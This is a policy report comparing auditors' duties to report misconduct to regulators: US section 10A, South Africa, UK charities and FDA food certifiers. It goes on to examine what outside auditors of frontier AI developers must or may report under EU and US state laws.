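GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, made two counts of the reports in the rule's early years. Its *Securities Exchange Act* (2000) found six by 14 December 1999, and its *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) found 29 by 15 May 2003. In 2025 the SEC put the average over 29 years at about five a year.

| Period | Reports | Rough yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 to mid-December 1999 | 6 | 1.5 |
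| Mid-December 1999 to mid-May 2003 | 23 | 6.7 |
| The whole 29 years | about 145, as the average implies | 5 |

The SEC's average includes notices from companies as well as reports from auditors, so the number of auditors who have reported a client directly to the SEC is presumably smaller. The SEC receives so few reports that it let its official approval to collect them lapse in 2021. Under US paperwork rules, a requirement that produces fewer than ten reports a year does not count as a collection of information. The SEC later asked for the approval back in case the number reached ten. It estimates that the paperwork under Rule 10A-1 takes a total of five hours a year nationwide.

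The number of companies that file audited accounts with the SEC has varied, but if it is about 7,000, five reports a year would be one for every 1,400 annual audits. Most companies do not commit serious fraud, though, so a better comparison is with the number of problems the SEC finds by other means. Its enforcement staff told GAO in 2003 that they had handled about 600 cases in the previous financial year, and that about 23 per cent of these, or nearly 140, involved accounting or auditing. Section 10A was producing about seven reports a year at the time. Many of the 140 cases may not have required a report, because the company had deceived its auditor or corrected the problem. Even so, the SEC evidently learnt of most accounting misconduct without a section 10A report.

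The few reports that the SEC received were useful. SEC officials told GAO that they investigated every one. By May 2003, the SEC had taken action against eight of the 29 companies involved, was actively investigating ten and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action. It might close a case because the company no longer traded publicly, had very few assets or had gone out of business, which suggests that some reports came late or concerned very small firms. In other cases the company had taken steps that satisfied the SEC, such as having its quarterly accounts reviewed.

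Of the 29 reports, 18 led to action or a continuing investigation. We would expect such a high rate if auditors reported only the most blatant cases. A duty that also brought in less clear-cut cases would probably have a lower success rate but might uncover more fraud.

### Why the number is so low

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main professional body for US accountants, told GAO that it believed management or the board usually takes timely and appropriate action once an auditor raises an illegal act, often with help from lawyers, so no report is necessary. The SEC's 2025 statement describes the duty as giving auditors "additional leverage to prompt management to correct illegal acts". A finance director who knows that the SEC will be told within two days of a refusal has a good reason to correct the accounts.

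If this is right, the low count is a sign of success, but a duty that everyone ignored would also produce a low count. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how often auditors report illegal acts to management and the audit committee, and how companies respond. GAO and the SEC counted only the reports that reached the SEC.

The AICPA's explanation overlaps with another one, that the threshold is too high. An auditor must report only if the company fails to put things right, so a company that backdated contracts can avoid a report by correcting its accounts in time. This may benefit investors, who get accurate accounts sooner, but it makes repeat offenders harder for the SEC to spot, because it may never learn about the first offence. The auditor alone also judges whether the correction was adequate, usually while still being paid by the client.

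The SEC attributes its low forecast of future reports to section 10A's "high reporting threshold". That threshold must explain much of the shortage, since the three conclusions exclude breaches that are too small to affect the accounts and those that the company has fixed. But it cannot explain why the yearly rate more than quadrupled after 1999, because Congress did not change the three conclusions. Auditors may have become more familiar with the rule, or more afraid of breaking it after the SEC brought its first cases against silent auditors in October 2000. There may also have been more fraud to find, as this was the period of Enron and WorldCom. The numbers are too small to choose confidently between these explanations.

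Reports have averaged about five a year since 2003, slightly fewer than just before. The Sarbanes-Oxley reforms, which gave auditors more independence from management, therefore did not lead to a lasting rise in reports. Pressure from management may never have been the main obstacle, or the reforms may not have removed it. A more optimistic explanation is that stronger audit committees made companies correct more problems themselves.

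Auditors may also leave before the duty applies. The SEC received about 2,800 announcements of a change of auditor in the 2002 financial year, compared with seven reports a year. About half of the announcements came from companies that had to replace Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, after it stopped auditing public companies. Most of the remaining 1,400 or so were probably ordinary changes, such as a switch to an auditor with a lower fee. But the announcement must also disclose whether the departing auditor had told the company that it could no longer rely on management's statements, or that the auditor needed to widen its audit and had not done so. SEC staff read these announcements partly to look for missing section 10A reports. A researcher could identify the companies whose auditors left after giving such a warning and count how many later had to correct their accounts or faced fraud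 charges. A high proportion would suggest that auditors were resigning instead of reporting.

The most worrying possibility is that auditors avoid reaching the conclusions that would oblige them to report. They can do this without lying, by accepting a weak internal inquiry as "appropriate" action or deciding after a long discussion that a false sale was just below the level that matters to investors. In 2000 SEC officials told GAO that the reasons for the low number of reports ranged from companies resolving the problem to auditors deciding that no report was required. The AICPA accepted only the first reason.

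GAO found that, besides the six reports, the SEC had identified seven cases in which an auditor might have had to report. The SEC decided that four showed no sign of illegal acts requiring a report, and the other three became active enforcement cases. If all three were real failures to report, auditors would have missed three of the nine reports due in the first four years. These are far too few cases for a reliable estimate, and the SEC could count only the failures it had noticed.

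A study of audit files could separate these explanations much better than the counts do. The PCAOB inspects audit firms' work, so it could draw one sample of audits from companies that later admitted fraud and another at random, and record how far each auditor got through the steps of section 10A. The random sample is necessary because later frauds are the cases where correction failed, so studying them alone would make auditors look worse than they are. If most of the files ended with a genuine correction, the AICPA would be largely right. Serious breaches that auditors had set aside as too small to matter to the accounts would suggest that the threshold keeps the number of reports low. Files that ended in an early resignation, or that held strong evidence of fraud and no conclusion about it, would show auditors avoiding the duty to report.

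### Auditors who stayed silent

By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report under section 10A, about one for every four reports it had received. Six had settled. The auditors in five of these accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC, and those in the sixth paid financial penalties. The seventh was still in court. Some of the auditors also faced other charges, such as falsely stating that a company's accounts followed accounting rules.

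The statute makes it hard to punish an auditor merely for staying silent. Its special civil penalty applies only to an auditor who "willfully" violates the last two steps, either by failing to report or resign when the company fails to notify the SEC, or by resigning without sending the report. An auditor who never reported to the board has not reached those steps. The SEC can still use its general powers against such an auditor, but it must show that the auditor had concluded, or should have concluded, that the act was material and that the company was not dealing with it.

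In September 2024 the SEC sued a Nigerian audit firm, Olayinka Oyebola & Co, and its chief executive. According to the Auditor Liability Bulletin's *SEC Suspends and Federal Court Fines Nigerian Audit Firm and its CEO* (2025), the SEC alleged that both knew a client had filed audit reports with the firm's forged letterhead and the chief executive's forged signature. The reports massively overstated the value of three US companies. The SEC accused both of deliberately failing to tell the client's audit committee, the PCAOB or the SEC, and accused the chief executive of misleading another auditor about forged bank records. In August 2025 they agreed to pay $100,000 each, without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC also suspended them, and they can apply for reinstatement after six years. Because the SEC accused them of actively helping a fraud, we can infer little from the case about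 how it would treat an auditor who merely ignored one.

The Auditor Liability Bulletin's *SEC Settles with Audit Partner for Failures Related to FTX Audit* (2026) describes a settled SEC order against Francis Decker over audits of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The SEC found that Decker, who had led two audits of FTX for the firm Prager Metis, did not understand the company or the crypto markets well enough and had not been sceptical enough. It did not accuse him of hiding a fraud he had discovered, so a stricter duty to report would probably not have helped. AI auditors may also miss problems, because they will have to examine systems that even the developers only partly understand.

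Overall enforcement against auditors has recently weakened. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51, and that its financial penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million. These cases cover many kinds of misconduct, and a missing section 10A report is probably seldom the main charge. Thomson Reuters' *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025* (2026) says the PCAOB brought about 84 per cent of the year's cases before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July. An auditor that stays silent in 2026 probably faces less risk of punishment than it would have two years earlier.

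### The attempt to make auditors look harder

The PCAOB has also tried to address illegal acts that auditors never find, and so cannot report. Section 10A requires audits to include procedures for detecting illegal acts only if the acts would have a "direct and material" effect on the figures in the accounts. Breaking tax law has a direct effect because it changes the tax a company owes, while breaking an environmental law usually has an indirect effect, through a later fine or lawsuit. Under the PCAOB's existing standard, which dates from 1988, auditors do not normally search for illegal acts with indirect effects, although they must respond if they come across them.

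In June 2023 the PCAOB (2023) proposed to drop this distinction, arguing that it had confused investors and that breaches of money-laundering and environmental rules can lead to very large fines. Auditors would have had to identify every law whose breach could reasonably have a material effect on the accounts, assess the risk that the company had broken it, and look for signs that it had. They would also have had to tell management and the audit committee about possible breaches and the results of their evaluation. The proposal left section 10A's route to the SEC in place, so any extra reports would have come from auditors discovering more possible breaches.

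Audit firms and state accountancy societies objected to the proposal. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, and the US Chamber of Commerce organised a letter-writing campaign, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB calls off NOCLAR for this year* (NOCLAR means non-compliance with laws and regulations). The opponents' concern about expertise was reasonable, because an accountant can tell that a company recorded a sale in the wrong year but may struggle to judge whether a factory has broken its pollution permit. But auditors already hire specialists for work such as valuing property, and the proposal included rules for working with them.

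The PCAOB held a public discussion in March 2024 and briefly reopened the proposal for comments. In November, soon after Donald Trump won the presidential election, a spokesperson said the board would take no further action on it that year (Ho, 2024, *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now*). The board's new leaders then dropped nearly all the projects they had inherited, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026).

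Weeks later, the board asked the public about its priorities, including whether to revisit the abandoned project, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Seeks Public Input on Standard Setting Priorities for the First Time* (2026). It revised its agenda around the start of October, after what Hagy's *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (2026) calls its first-ever public comment period. By November 2026, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* again listed non-compliance among its current projects. Staff are considering how to modernise the old standard and align it with section 10A, but they are still preparing a plan and have set no date for a proposal. The new version may well require less of auditors than the 2023 one, since the agenda refers to a "scalable, risk-based approach".

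Accountants in many other countries follow a code from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants. The code has covered clients' breaches of the law since 2017. In 2012 the board proposed making auditors report some suspected illegal acts to an authority, but it dropped the requirement after objections. Under the rules it adopted, the auditor must raise the matter with the client, press the client to act and consider whether further action is needed in the public interest. That may include telling an authority, even when no law requires it, and the code does not treat such a disclosure as a breach of confidentiality. National law can still forbid disclosure. The auditor should consider whether the law would protect it from lawsuits, and may go to the authority immediately if an imminent breach would cause substantial harm to investors, employees or the public.

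The code therefore mostly gives a right to report, but it covers some serious matters that section 10A does not, because it extends to public health, safety and environmental laws that are fundamental to the client's business. In the United States, the AICPA's confidentiality rule generally requires an accountant to get the client's consent before disclosing information, unless the law compels disclosure. A US audit firm whose serious finding falls short of section 10A's threshold will therefore usually have neither a duty nor a clear right to tell the SEC.

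## What happens where the threshold is lower or the auditor checks safety?

In the first three months of 2025, South African auditors reported 109 suspected irregularities to their regulator, about as many reports as the SEC receives in 22 years. South African law requires auditors to report before the client has had time to correct the problem, so many more cases reach an authority. Auditors of UK charities also have a low threshold for reporting, but the charity regulator found that most auditors with a clear duty to report had not done so. US food safety certifiers must report dangers to public health even if no one has broken a rule.

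### South Africa: report first, discuss afterwards

South Africa passed its Auditing Profession Act 2005 after a series of corporate scandals had weakened trust in auditors. The Act requires auditors to report "reportable irregularities", which are unlawful acts or omissions by the people who manage the client. The conduct must also be fraudulent or amount to theft, seriously breach a manager's duty to the organisation or its investors, or be likely to cause a material financial loss. Theft by a junior clerk would not normally count, because the clerk is not a manager. The failed-filter case would not normally count either, unless the developer's public claim about its filter amounted to fraud or some other unlawful act.

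Section 45 of the *Auditing Profession Act, 2005* (2005), as published on acts.co.za, applies to an auditor who "is satisfied or has reason to believe" that an irregularity has taken place or is taking place. The auditor must send a written report "without delay" to the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA), which registers and disciplines the country's auditors. Mondaq's legal commentary *What are the evidentiary requirements for making an RI report* concludes from this wording that the legislature deliberately set a low standard of evidence for the first report, which comes before the auditor finds out whether the suspicion was right.

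acts.co.za's *Duty to report on irregularities* contains the later steps. Suppose that the maker of medical scanners in the US example were South African, and that its auditor decided on Friday 6 February that managers had probably backdated the sales contracts. If the auditor sends IRBA a first report on Monday 9 February, it has until Thursday 12 February to tell the company's board in writing and enclose a copy. It must then try to discuss the report with the board and give the board a chance to respond.

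By Wednesday 11 March, 30 days after the first report, the auditor must send IRBA a second report with supporting evidence. It must state that there was no irregularity, that the irregularity has stopped and the company has taken adequate steps to prevent or recover any loss, or that the irregularity is continuing. If it is continuing, IRBA must pass the report to any appropriate regulator as soon as possible.

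Under the US rule, the company could have kept the matter from the SEC by correcting its accounts in February. In South Africa, a correction changes only the content of the second report. IRBA still learns of the offence, although section 45 does not require IRBA to tell other regulators about a problem that has stopped.

Having a single recipient spares the auditor from working out which regulator is responsible, but it slows urgent warnings. IRBA does not have to alert the regulator with power over the client until it receives the auditor's second report, which may come a month after the first. That delay may be acceptable for backdated contracts, but it would be much harder to justify when people's lives are in danger.

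Since 2021 the law has also barred the client from removing the auditor between the first report and the second, and required an individual auditor who leaves the audit firm in that period to hand the matter over properly. This prevents a client from ending an investigation by dismissing the auditor. But the protection lasts only about a month, so it does little for an auditor worried about losing next year's work.

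Section 45 also helps to expose auditors who stayed silent. If a client becomes insolvent, the person who takes charge of its affairs can ask the auditor for any report the auditor should have made. The auditor must then either send a report and explain the delay, or state that none was necessary and justify that opinion. The South African rule at least gives investigators a stated position to test, whereas in the London Capital & Finance case the FCA had to reconstruct PwC's suspicions from internal messages.

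IRBA (2025) received 108 second reports to match the 109 first reports from January to March 2025.

| Auditor's conclusion in the second report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The irregularity is continuing | 75 | 69% |
| It has stopped | 27 | 25% |
| It did not exist | 6 | 6% |

If that quarter was typical, IRBA receives about 440 first reports a year, or one for every eight of the country's 3,429 registered auditors. The duty covers many kinds of organisation, which partly explains the volume. The industries IRBA lists for auditors' clients include banks, mines, churches, beauty salons and taxi associations.

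The continuing irregularities most often involved company law, income tax, pension funds and unemployment insurance. Others concerned value-added tax, higher education, labour law and corruption. These categories do not separate trivial reports from serious ones, because a breach of company law could be a late set of accounts or a director emptying the company's bank account. According to the second reports, about a quarter of the irregularities had stopped within the 30 days, and in those cases the auditor had to be satisfied that the client had dealt adequately with any loss.

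Only six reports turned out to be false alarms, which is surprisingly few for a rule that requires only a reason to believe. This may be because most reports concern matters that documents can settle, such as whether a company has paid its tax. Auditors may also investigate quietly until they are nearly certain before sending the first report, despite the instruction to report without delay. They may also be reluctant to tell the regulator, a month after accusing a client, that the accusation was unfounded.

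The South African figures are also weak evidence against the American accountants' argument that the SEC receives few reports because companies usually put things right once an auditor complains. South African auditors judged that about seven in ten of the irregularities were still continuing a month after they had reported them. The evidence is weak because the clients and offences are different, some breaches take longer than a month to correct, and a small company may fear a letter to the tax authority much less than a listed company fears an SEC investigation.

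IRBA sent all the continuing cases to the relevant authorities, but its figures do not show whether the tax authority or the pensions regulator acted on them, or how many reports auditors should have made. Failing to report an irregularity was not among the eight kinds of misconduct in IRBA's disciplinary cases in mid-2025, although a charge of failing to exercise due care could cover it. The absence of a specific charge may mean that South African auditors comply well with the duty to report, or that IRBA seldom discovers when they do not.

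### UK charities: how many auditors comply

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, has measured compliance directly. Charity auditors must report matters of material significance to it, a phrase that means much the same as it does for auditors of financial firms. Independent examiners, who carry out a lighter check on the accounts of smaller charities, have the same duty.

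The Charity Commission's *Matters of material significance reportable to UK charity regulators* (2020) lists nine matters that auditors must report. The UK's three charity regulators agreed on the list, which took effect in May 2017. Several of the nine concern money, such as fraud, failures of financial control and badly managed conflicts of interest. Others cover money laundering, support for terrorism and breaches of a regulator's orders. Auditors must also report evidence that a charity's work has put the people it cares for at significant risk of abuse or mistreatment. An auditor who finds such evidence while checking a care home's accounts must report it even if it doesn't affect the accounts, but need not search for it.

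The guidance keeps the threshold low. A questionable £1,000 invoice may be too small to matter in the accounts of a charity that spends more than £100,000 a year. But it may be reportable as a sign of dishonesty and weak controls if it relates to improper spending by a trustee (a member of the charity's governing board) or a senior officer. The advice "When in doubt, report it" applies to auditors who are still undecided after reading the guidance.

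Auditors must report as soon as possible if they find an immediate risk to the charity's funds or a material loss through fraud, or if they doubt the integrity of the people in charge. In less urgent cases they normally talk to the trustees first. Auditors must report even if the trustees have already done so, because the trustees' account may be incomplete or selective.

When the regulators consulted the accountancy bodies on this guidance, some objected that two reports on one problem duplicated each other and that the advice on doubtful cases would lead to unnecessary reports. The regulators kept both rules, according to the Charity Commission's *Matters of material significance* (2020). Some respondents also wanted a promise that the regulator would never show the client what its auditor had written. The regulators refused because the law guarantees such secrecy only where telling the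 client could amount to tipping off under money-laundering law. They accepted that requiring immediate reports conflicted with auditing standards, which usually expect the auditor to talk to the client first, and they clarified the timing.

The eighth matter on the list is the easiest to check. Auditors must report to the regulator when they give a modified opinion, meaning they found the accounts wrong in some respect or could not obtain enough evidence. They must also report an "emphasis of matter", a paragraph drawing attention to something important in the accounts, and any material uncertainty about whether the charity can continue operating. These all appear in the audit report, which the charity later files with the Commission. The Commission can therefore search the filed accounts for the standard headings and count how many of those auditors reported to it.

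The Charity Commission's *Reporting of matters of material significance by auditors* (2018) describes the first such check, which covered audit opinions from May to October 2017.

| What the auditor had written | Reports due | Reports received |
|---|---|---|
| Modified opinion only | 28 | 3 |
| Modified opinion and emphasis of matter | 6 | 3 |
| Emphasis of matter only | 75 | 20 |
| Uncertainty about survival only | 5 | 2 |
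| Total | 114 | 28 |

Auditors failed to send three-quarters of the required reports. Those who had given only a modified opinion reported least often, though the numbers are small. A modified opinion is usually a more serious conclusion than an emphasis of matter. The ten largest charity audit firms sent 8 of the 20 reports required of them, and smaller firms under the same professional body sent 20 of 87.

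Many of the reports that did arrive were late. Only six of the 28 reached the Commission by the day after the auditor signed the opinion, and eight took more than a month. A prompt report can warn the Commission before it receives the accounts, which charities have ten months to file. Seven of the 114 charities filed more than 100 days after the audit, so prompt reports from their auditors would have given the Commission more than three months' extra warning.

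The check also found another 38 charities whose auditors had added an emphasis of matter only because the official accounting regulations referred to an outdated standard. Neither the charities nor their auditors could do anything about that, so the regulators removed such cases from the list in November 2017. The Commission left them out of its count, but they would have made up a quarter of all the reports due.

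The Charity Commission's *Following up our review of reporting of matters of material significance* (2018) describes how the auditors of the other 86 charities responded when asked to explain their missing reports. Most apologised for an oversight and sent the report. Some had misunderstood when the new rule began, relied on checklists that nobody had updated, or not realised that an emphasis of matter counted. Others had decided that the issue did not deserve the Commission's attention. Fear of the client is a poor explanation, because the auditors had already put their concerns in a document that the charity had to send to the Commission, so staying silent would have gained the client little except time.

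These auditors' explanations are plausible because the requirement was only a few months old, although they had an obvious reason to plead an innocent mistake, since the Commission could complain to their professional body. Twelve auditors did not reply at first. One had lost the right to practise, nine sent their reports after a telephone call, and two still refused. The Commission began referring those two to their professional body.

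The Commission and the accountancy bodies then ran training sessions and revised the guidance. The Commission warned that it would stop chasing auditors who failed to report and would refer them straight to their professional body. ACCA, another accountancy body, told members in *Charity reporting on matters of material significance* that such a referral would be a formal complaint. According to ICAEW's *Charity Commission urges auditors to meet MoMS reporting requirements*, the Commission began a second check, of opinions signed from May 2020 onwards, and received 53 per cent of the 354 reports it expected.

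Compliance had roughly doubled, though the training, the threat of complaints and familiarity with the rule could all have contributed. Nearly half of the reports were still missing three years after the rule began. Nigel Davies, the Commission's assistant director of accountancy services, thought auditors were generally aware of the duty but that "there is something missing" in practice. Some auditors still believed that the charity should report first, or that they did not need to report if it had.

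Compliance with the other eight matters could be better or worse. They require more judgement, and if an auditor says nothing about a suspected fraud, the Commission has no heading to search for. But auditors are less likely to forget a suspected fraud than paperwork about an opinion they have already given. Auditors may also never notice a fraud. The Charity Commission's *Accounts monitoring review* found that some auditors and examiners missed significant failings in the accounts they checked, and a duty to report cannot help with failings they miss.

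The Charity Commission opened 410 reports from auditors and examiners in the year to June 2025, according to its *Casework and registrations data*. Charities themselves sent 3,614 reports of serious incidents in the same year. Many incidents involve injuries or abuse that leave no trace in the accounts, so the gap does not show that auditors were failing. The number of auditors' reports has not grown since then. *Casework and registrations data* (2026) gives a total of 398 for the year to March 2026, although its four quarterly figures add up to 358.

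The Commission uses most of these reports as background intelligence, for example to see whether more charities are running short of money, but some matter much more. An audit firm was the first to alert it to problems at The Alternative Animal Sanctuary, and the resulting investigation led to the charity's closure in 2021 and action against two trustees. Amie Woods, the Commission's head of accountancy policy, told ICAEW of other cases in which an auditor failed to report a problem and the Commission discovered it by other means. An earlier warning might have helped those charities recover.

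### Comparing the three duties on accountants

| | US public companies | South Africa | UK charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a client prevent the report by correcting the problem? | Yes | No | Generally not, if the matter is on the list |
| Number of reports | About 5 a year | 109 in the first quarter of 2025 | 410 in the year to June 2025 |
| Use of the reports | By 2003, 18 of 29 had led to SEC action or a continuing investigation | IRBA referred all 75 continuing cases to other authorities | Mostly background intelligence, with some investigations |
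| Evidence of compliance | The SEC found three possible failures in the first four years | No failure to report among the kinds of misconduct in disciplinary cases in mid-2025 | 25% of required reports received in 2017 and 53% in 2020, for one of the nine matters |

The report counts are not directly comparable, because the US duty covers several thousand listed companies while the other two cover a great many small organisations. But the gap is so large that the threshold must explain much of it. A low threshold also makes the typical report less useful. The SEC could investigate every report it received, whereas the Charity Commission has to decide which of several hundred deserve attention. A regulator without the staff to sort through them would gain little from a low threshold, and might overlook the few urgent warnings among the routine ones.

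The charity checks also weaken the idea that a clear, low threshold is enough to make auditors report. In 2017 the auditors had almost nothing to decide, and most of them still sent no report. The difference between firms that year suggests that large audit firms with legal departments would probably do better than small charity auditors. The Commission found the failures only because it could compare auditors' reports with another record. IRBA and the SEC have no comparable list of the reports they should have received, so their auditors may have failed to report far more often than the low numbers of known failures suggest.

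### US food safety: reporting dangers rather than breaches

Food-safety auditors look for dangers to people, which accountants mostly come across by accident. The US Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to set up a system of private audits for foreign food producers, and the FDA published the rules in *Accreditation of Third-Party Certification Bodies to Conduct Food Safety Audits* (2015). The FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which approve private certifiers to inspect foreign food facilities and issue certificates. Importers need these certificates to join a voluntary FDA programme that speeds up the entry of their goods.

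The reporting rule, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a certifier to notify the FDA immediately if it discovers a condition that "could cause or contribute to" a serious danger to public health. Suppose a certifier visiting a cheese factory finds raw milk leaking into a tank of pasteurised milk. It must report the leak without having to show that anyone has fallen ill, that contaminated cheese has left the building or that the factory has broken a particular regulation. The factory gets no time to avoid the report by repairing the leak.

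Under this wording, the certifier must have discovered a condition, though it need only be one that "could" contribute to harm. A UK bank auditor has to report a reasonable belief that something may have happened, whereas a food certifier who suspects a leak may first have to find it. This suits a factory, where an inspector can usually look behind the tank or take a sample, but it works less well for dangers that are harder to confirm. The failed-filter case would probably meet a similar test, since the auditors have already seen the filter fail repeatedly.

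The duty applies to both regulatory and consultative audits. A regulatory audit determines whether the facility gets its certificate. A consultative audit is for the facility's own use, often to find and correct problems before a regulatory one. Including consultative audits prevents a factory from learning of a serious danger through one and keeping it quiet. It also gives a manager who is worried about the findings a reason to hire someone outside the programme, where this duty does not apply.

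A notification also has a consequence even if the FDA takes no action. Certifiers can verify most corrections by any reliable method, possibly including documents or photographs. But under the text in eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, certifiers who have notified the FDA of a serious risk must return to the site and check the correction before they can issue a certificate. In South Africa and at the Charity Commission, by contrast, what happens after a report depends largely on whether an official decides to pursue it.

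The arrangement's weakness is that nobody has to take part. The FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Accredited Third-Party Certification* describes the accreditation programme as voluntary, and most foreign producers can sell food in the United States without one of its certificates. Certifiers can also make a living from other audits, because supermarkets and manufacturers often require certificates from private food-safety schemes. A cheese factory can therefore avoid the FDA duty by staying out of the programme, whereas a bank cannot avoid the UK duty because it must have an auditor.

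Low participation would therefore be a bad sign for the programme, but it would not prove that the duty to report caused it. Certifiers must also arrive unannounced, according to the Federal Register text on vLex, and many factories may dislike surprise visits more than a remote chance that the certifier will report them. To gain accreditation, certifiers must demonstrate their competence, quality checks, record-keeping and safeguards against conflicts of interest, which costs money. The reward may also be too small, since faster entry is worth little to an importer whose goods already clear customs without trouble. To separate these causes, the FDA could ask certifiers and factories that considered joining but did not which requirements put them off.

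## What may or must AI auditors tell authorities today?

No AI law in force in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois requires a frontier developer's outside auditor to warn an authority about a grave finding. The developer has the duty to report, and it also passes on the results of any audit the law requires. A bill in the US Congress would require certain auditors to report an imminent catastrophe within 72 hours. For now, what US auditors may report depends mainly on their contracts. EU law offers more protection, mostly to individual evaluators.

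| Law or code | Who reports, and to whom | Must the outside auditor warn an authority itself? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider reports serious incidents to national authorities | Only certifying bodies, and only about decisions on certificates |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, general-purpose models | The developer reports serious incidents to the European AI Office | No |
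| EU Digital Services Act | The platform sends its full audit report to the European Commission and a national regulator | No, but the Commission can question the auditor |
| California, SB 53 | The developer reports incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | No, and the law requires no audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer reports incidents to the state | No, and the law requires no audit |
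| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer reports incidents and sends a redacted audit report to the state | No |
| California, AB 1405 | The auditor reports to its client | No |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | A licensed auditor reports to the Secretary of Commerce | Yes, if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices or hiring, and another for general-purpose models. Some high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body, which is usually a private organisation that a national authority has approved to check products. Under article 45, a notified body must tell that authority when it refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws a certificate. A finding serious enough to make the client lose its certificate therefore reaches an authority whether or not the client agrees.

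The client can often prevent a report to the authority by correcting the fault. When a certified system no longer meets the requirements, Article 44 lets a notified body set a deadline for repairs, and the provider keeps the certificate if it meets that deadline. The rule resembles the US one for public-company auditors because under both, the authority hears mainly about clients that did not correct the problem.

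Few AI developers will deal with a notified body. Providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including hiring software, assess themselves. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them until as late as December 2027 or August 2028, so notified bodies have had little chance to apply their reporting duty to AI. General-purpose models need no certificate, so the failed-filter case would never come before a notified body.

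Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. A code of practice sets out how they can comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta has declined and must show by other means that it complies. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists the code's reporting deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

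Each deadline applies only after something has gone wrong. In the failed-filter case, the filter failed in an auditor's tests without causing any deaths or leaks, so the developer would have no incident to report. The developer would still have to assess and reduce the risk of its model helping someone make a biological weapon, and may well be breaking that obligation by not fixing the filter.

The code also asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Evaluation teams should get enough computing power and information, and Kodama and Chen give a recommended minimum of 20 business days' access before release. The code asks developers to include any available reports by these evaluators in what they send the AI Office, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The reports therefore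 again reach the AI Office through the developer, whose own contract with the evaluator may limit what it has to pass on.

The AI Act lets some outside experts approach the AI Office directly. Under article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts work for the authority, so they have no client to please. But the panel might not know what a developer has shown its auditor, and it is not required to send an alert.

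The EU's older rules for large online platforms give the regulator much better access to audit results. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit each year. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform may remove confidential material from the copy it publishes, but must send the complete report to the Commission and to the regulator in the country where it is established. The platform must also explain within a month how it will act on the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

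The auditor has no duty to contact the Commission between reports. But article 67 lets the Commission ask the audit firm for information about a suspected breach, and under the Act the auditor's confidentiality must not obstruct supervision. An auditor that discovers in March that a platform has been hiding a dangerous fault could therefore finish its report as usual and wait for questions. The Commission would probably learn of the fault eventually, but possibly months after it could have used the information.

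### The state laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws for frontier developers. The laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on the same day in January 2027, but audits under SB 315 begin a year later.

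All three laws require the developer to report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois set the same deadlines. For incidents that pose no imminent danger, they allow 72 hours and California allows 15 days. California and Illinois also require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

Although the failed filter would not count as an incident, the developer may still have broken the law. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which includes a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths by helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer that says publicly that its filter works while its engineers know that it fails would have trouble showing that it spoke in good faith. It could face a penalty of up to $1 million, but California's attorney general would first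 have to find out, and the law gives the auditor who holds the evidence no role in informing the attorney general.

One version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, with the results going to the attorney general, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. The final law left this requirement out. Even that version would have delivered findings at the end of an audit and would not have covered urgent discoveries made during one.

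Illinois requires annual audits but lets the developer redact the report before the state sees it. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must describe any material departure from the law and the reasons for it, assess the developer's internal controls and sign the report. The developer may then remove material to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

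In the failed-filter case, the developer could properly redact the wording that defeats the filter. It might also redact how often the wording works, or how long its engineers have known, and again cite public safety. The published copy must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it as far as secrecy permits. The developer must also keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could presumably obtain it in an investigation. But the attorney general would need some reason to open an investigation, and the developer might have redacted the passage that would provide one.

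The auditor would know what the redactions concealed. Neither law firm describes any obligation or express right for the auditor to tell the state that the redactions were misleading. In Illinois, the auditor therefore has access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but the state authority sees only what the developer leaves unredacted.

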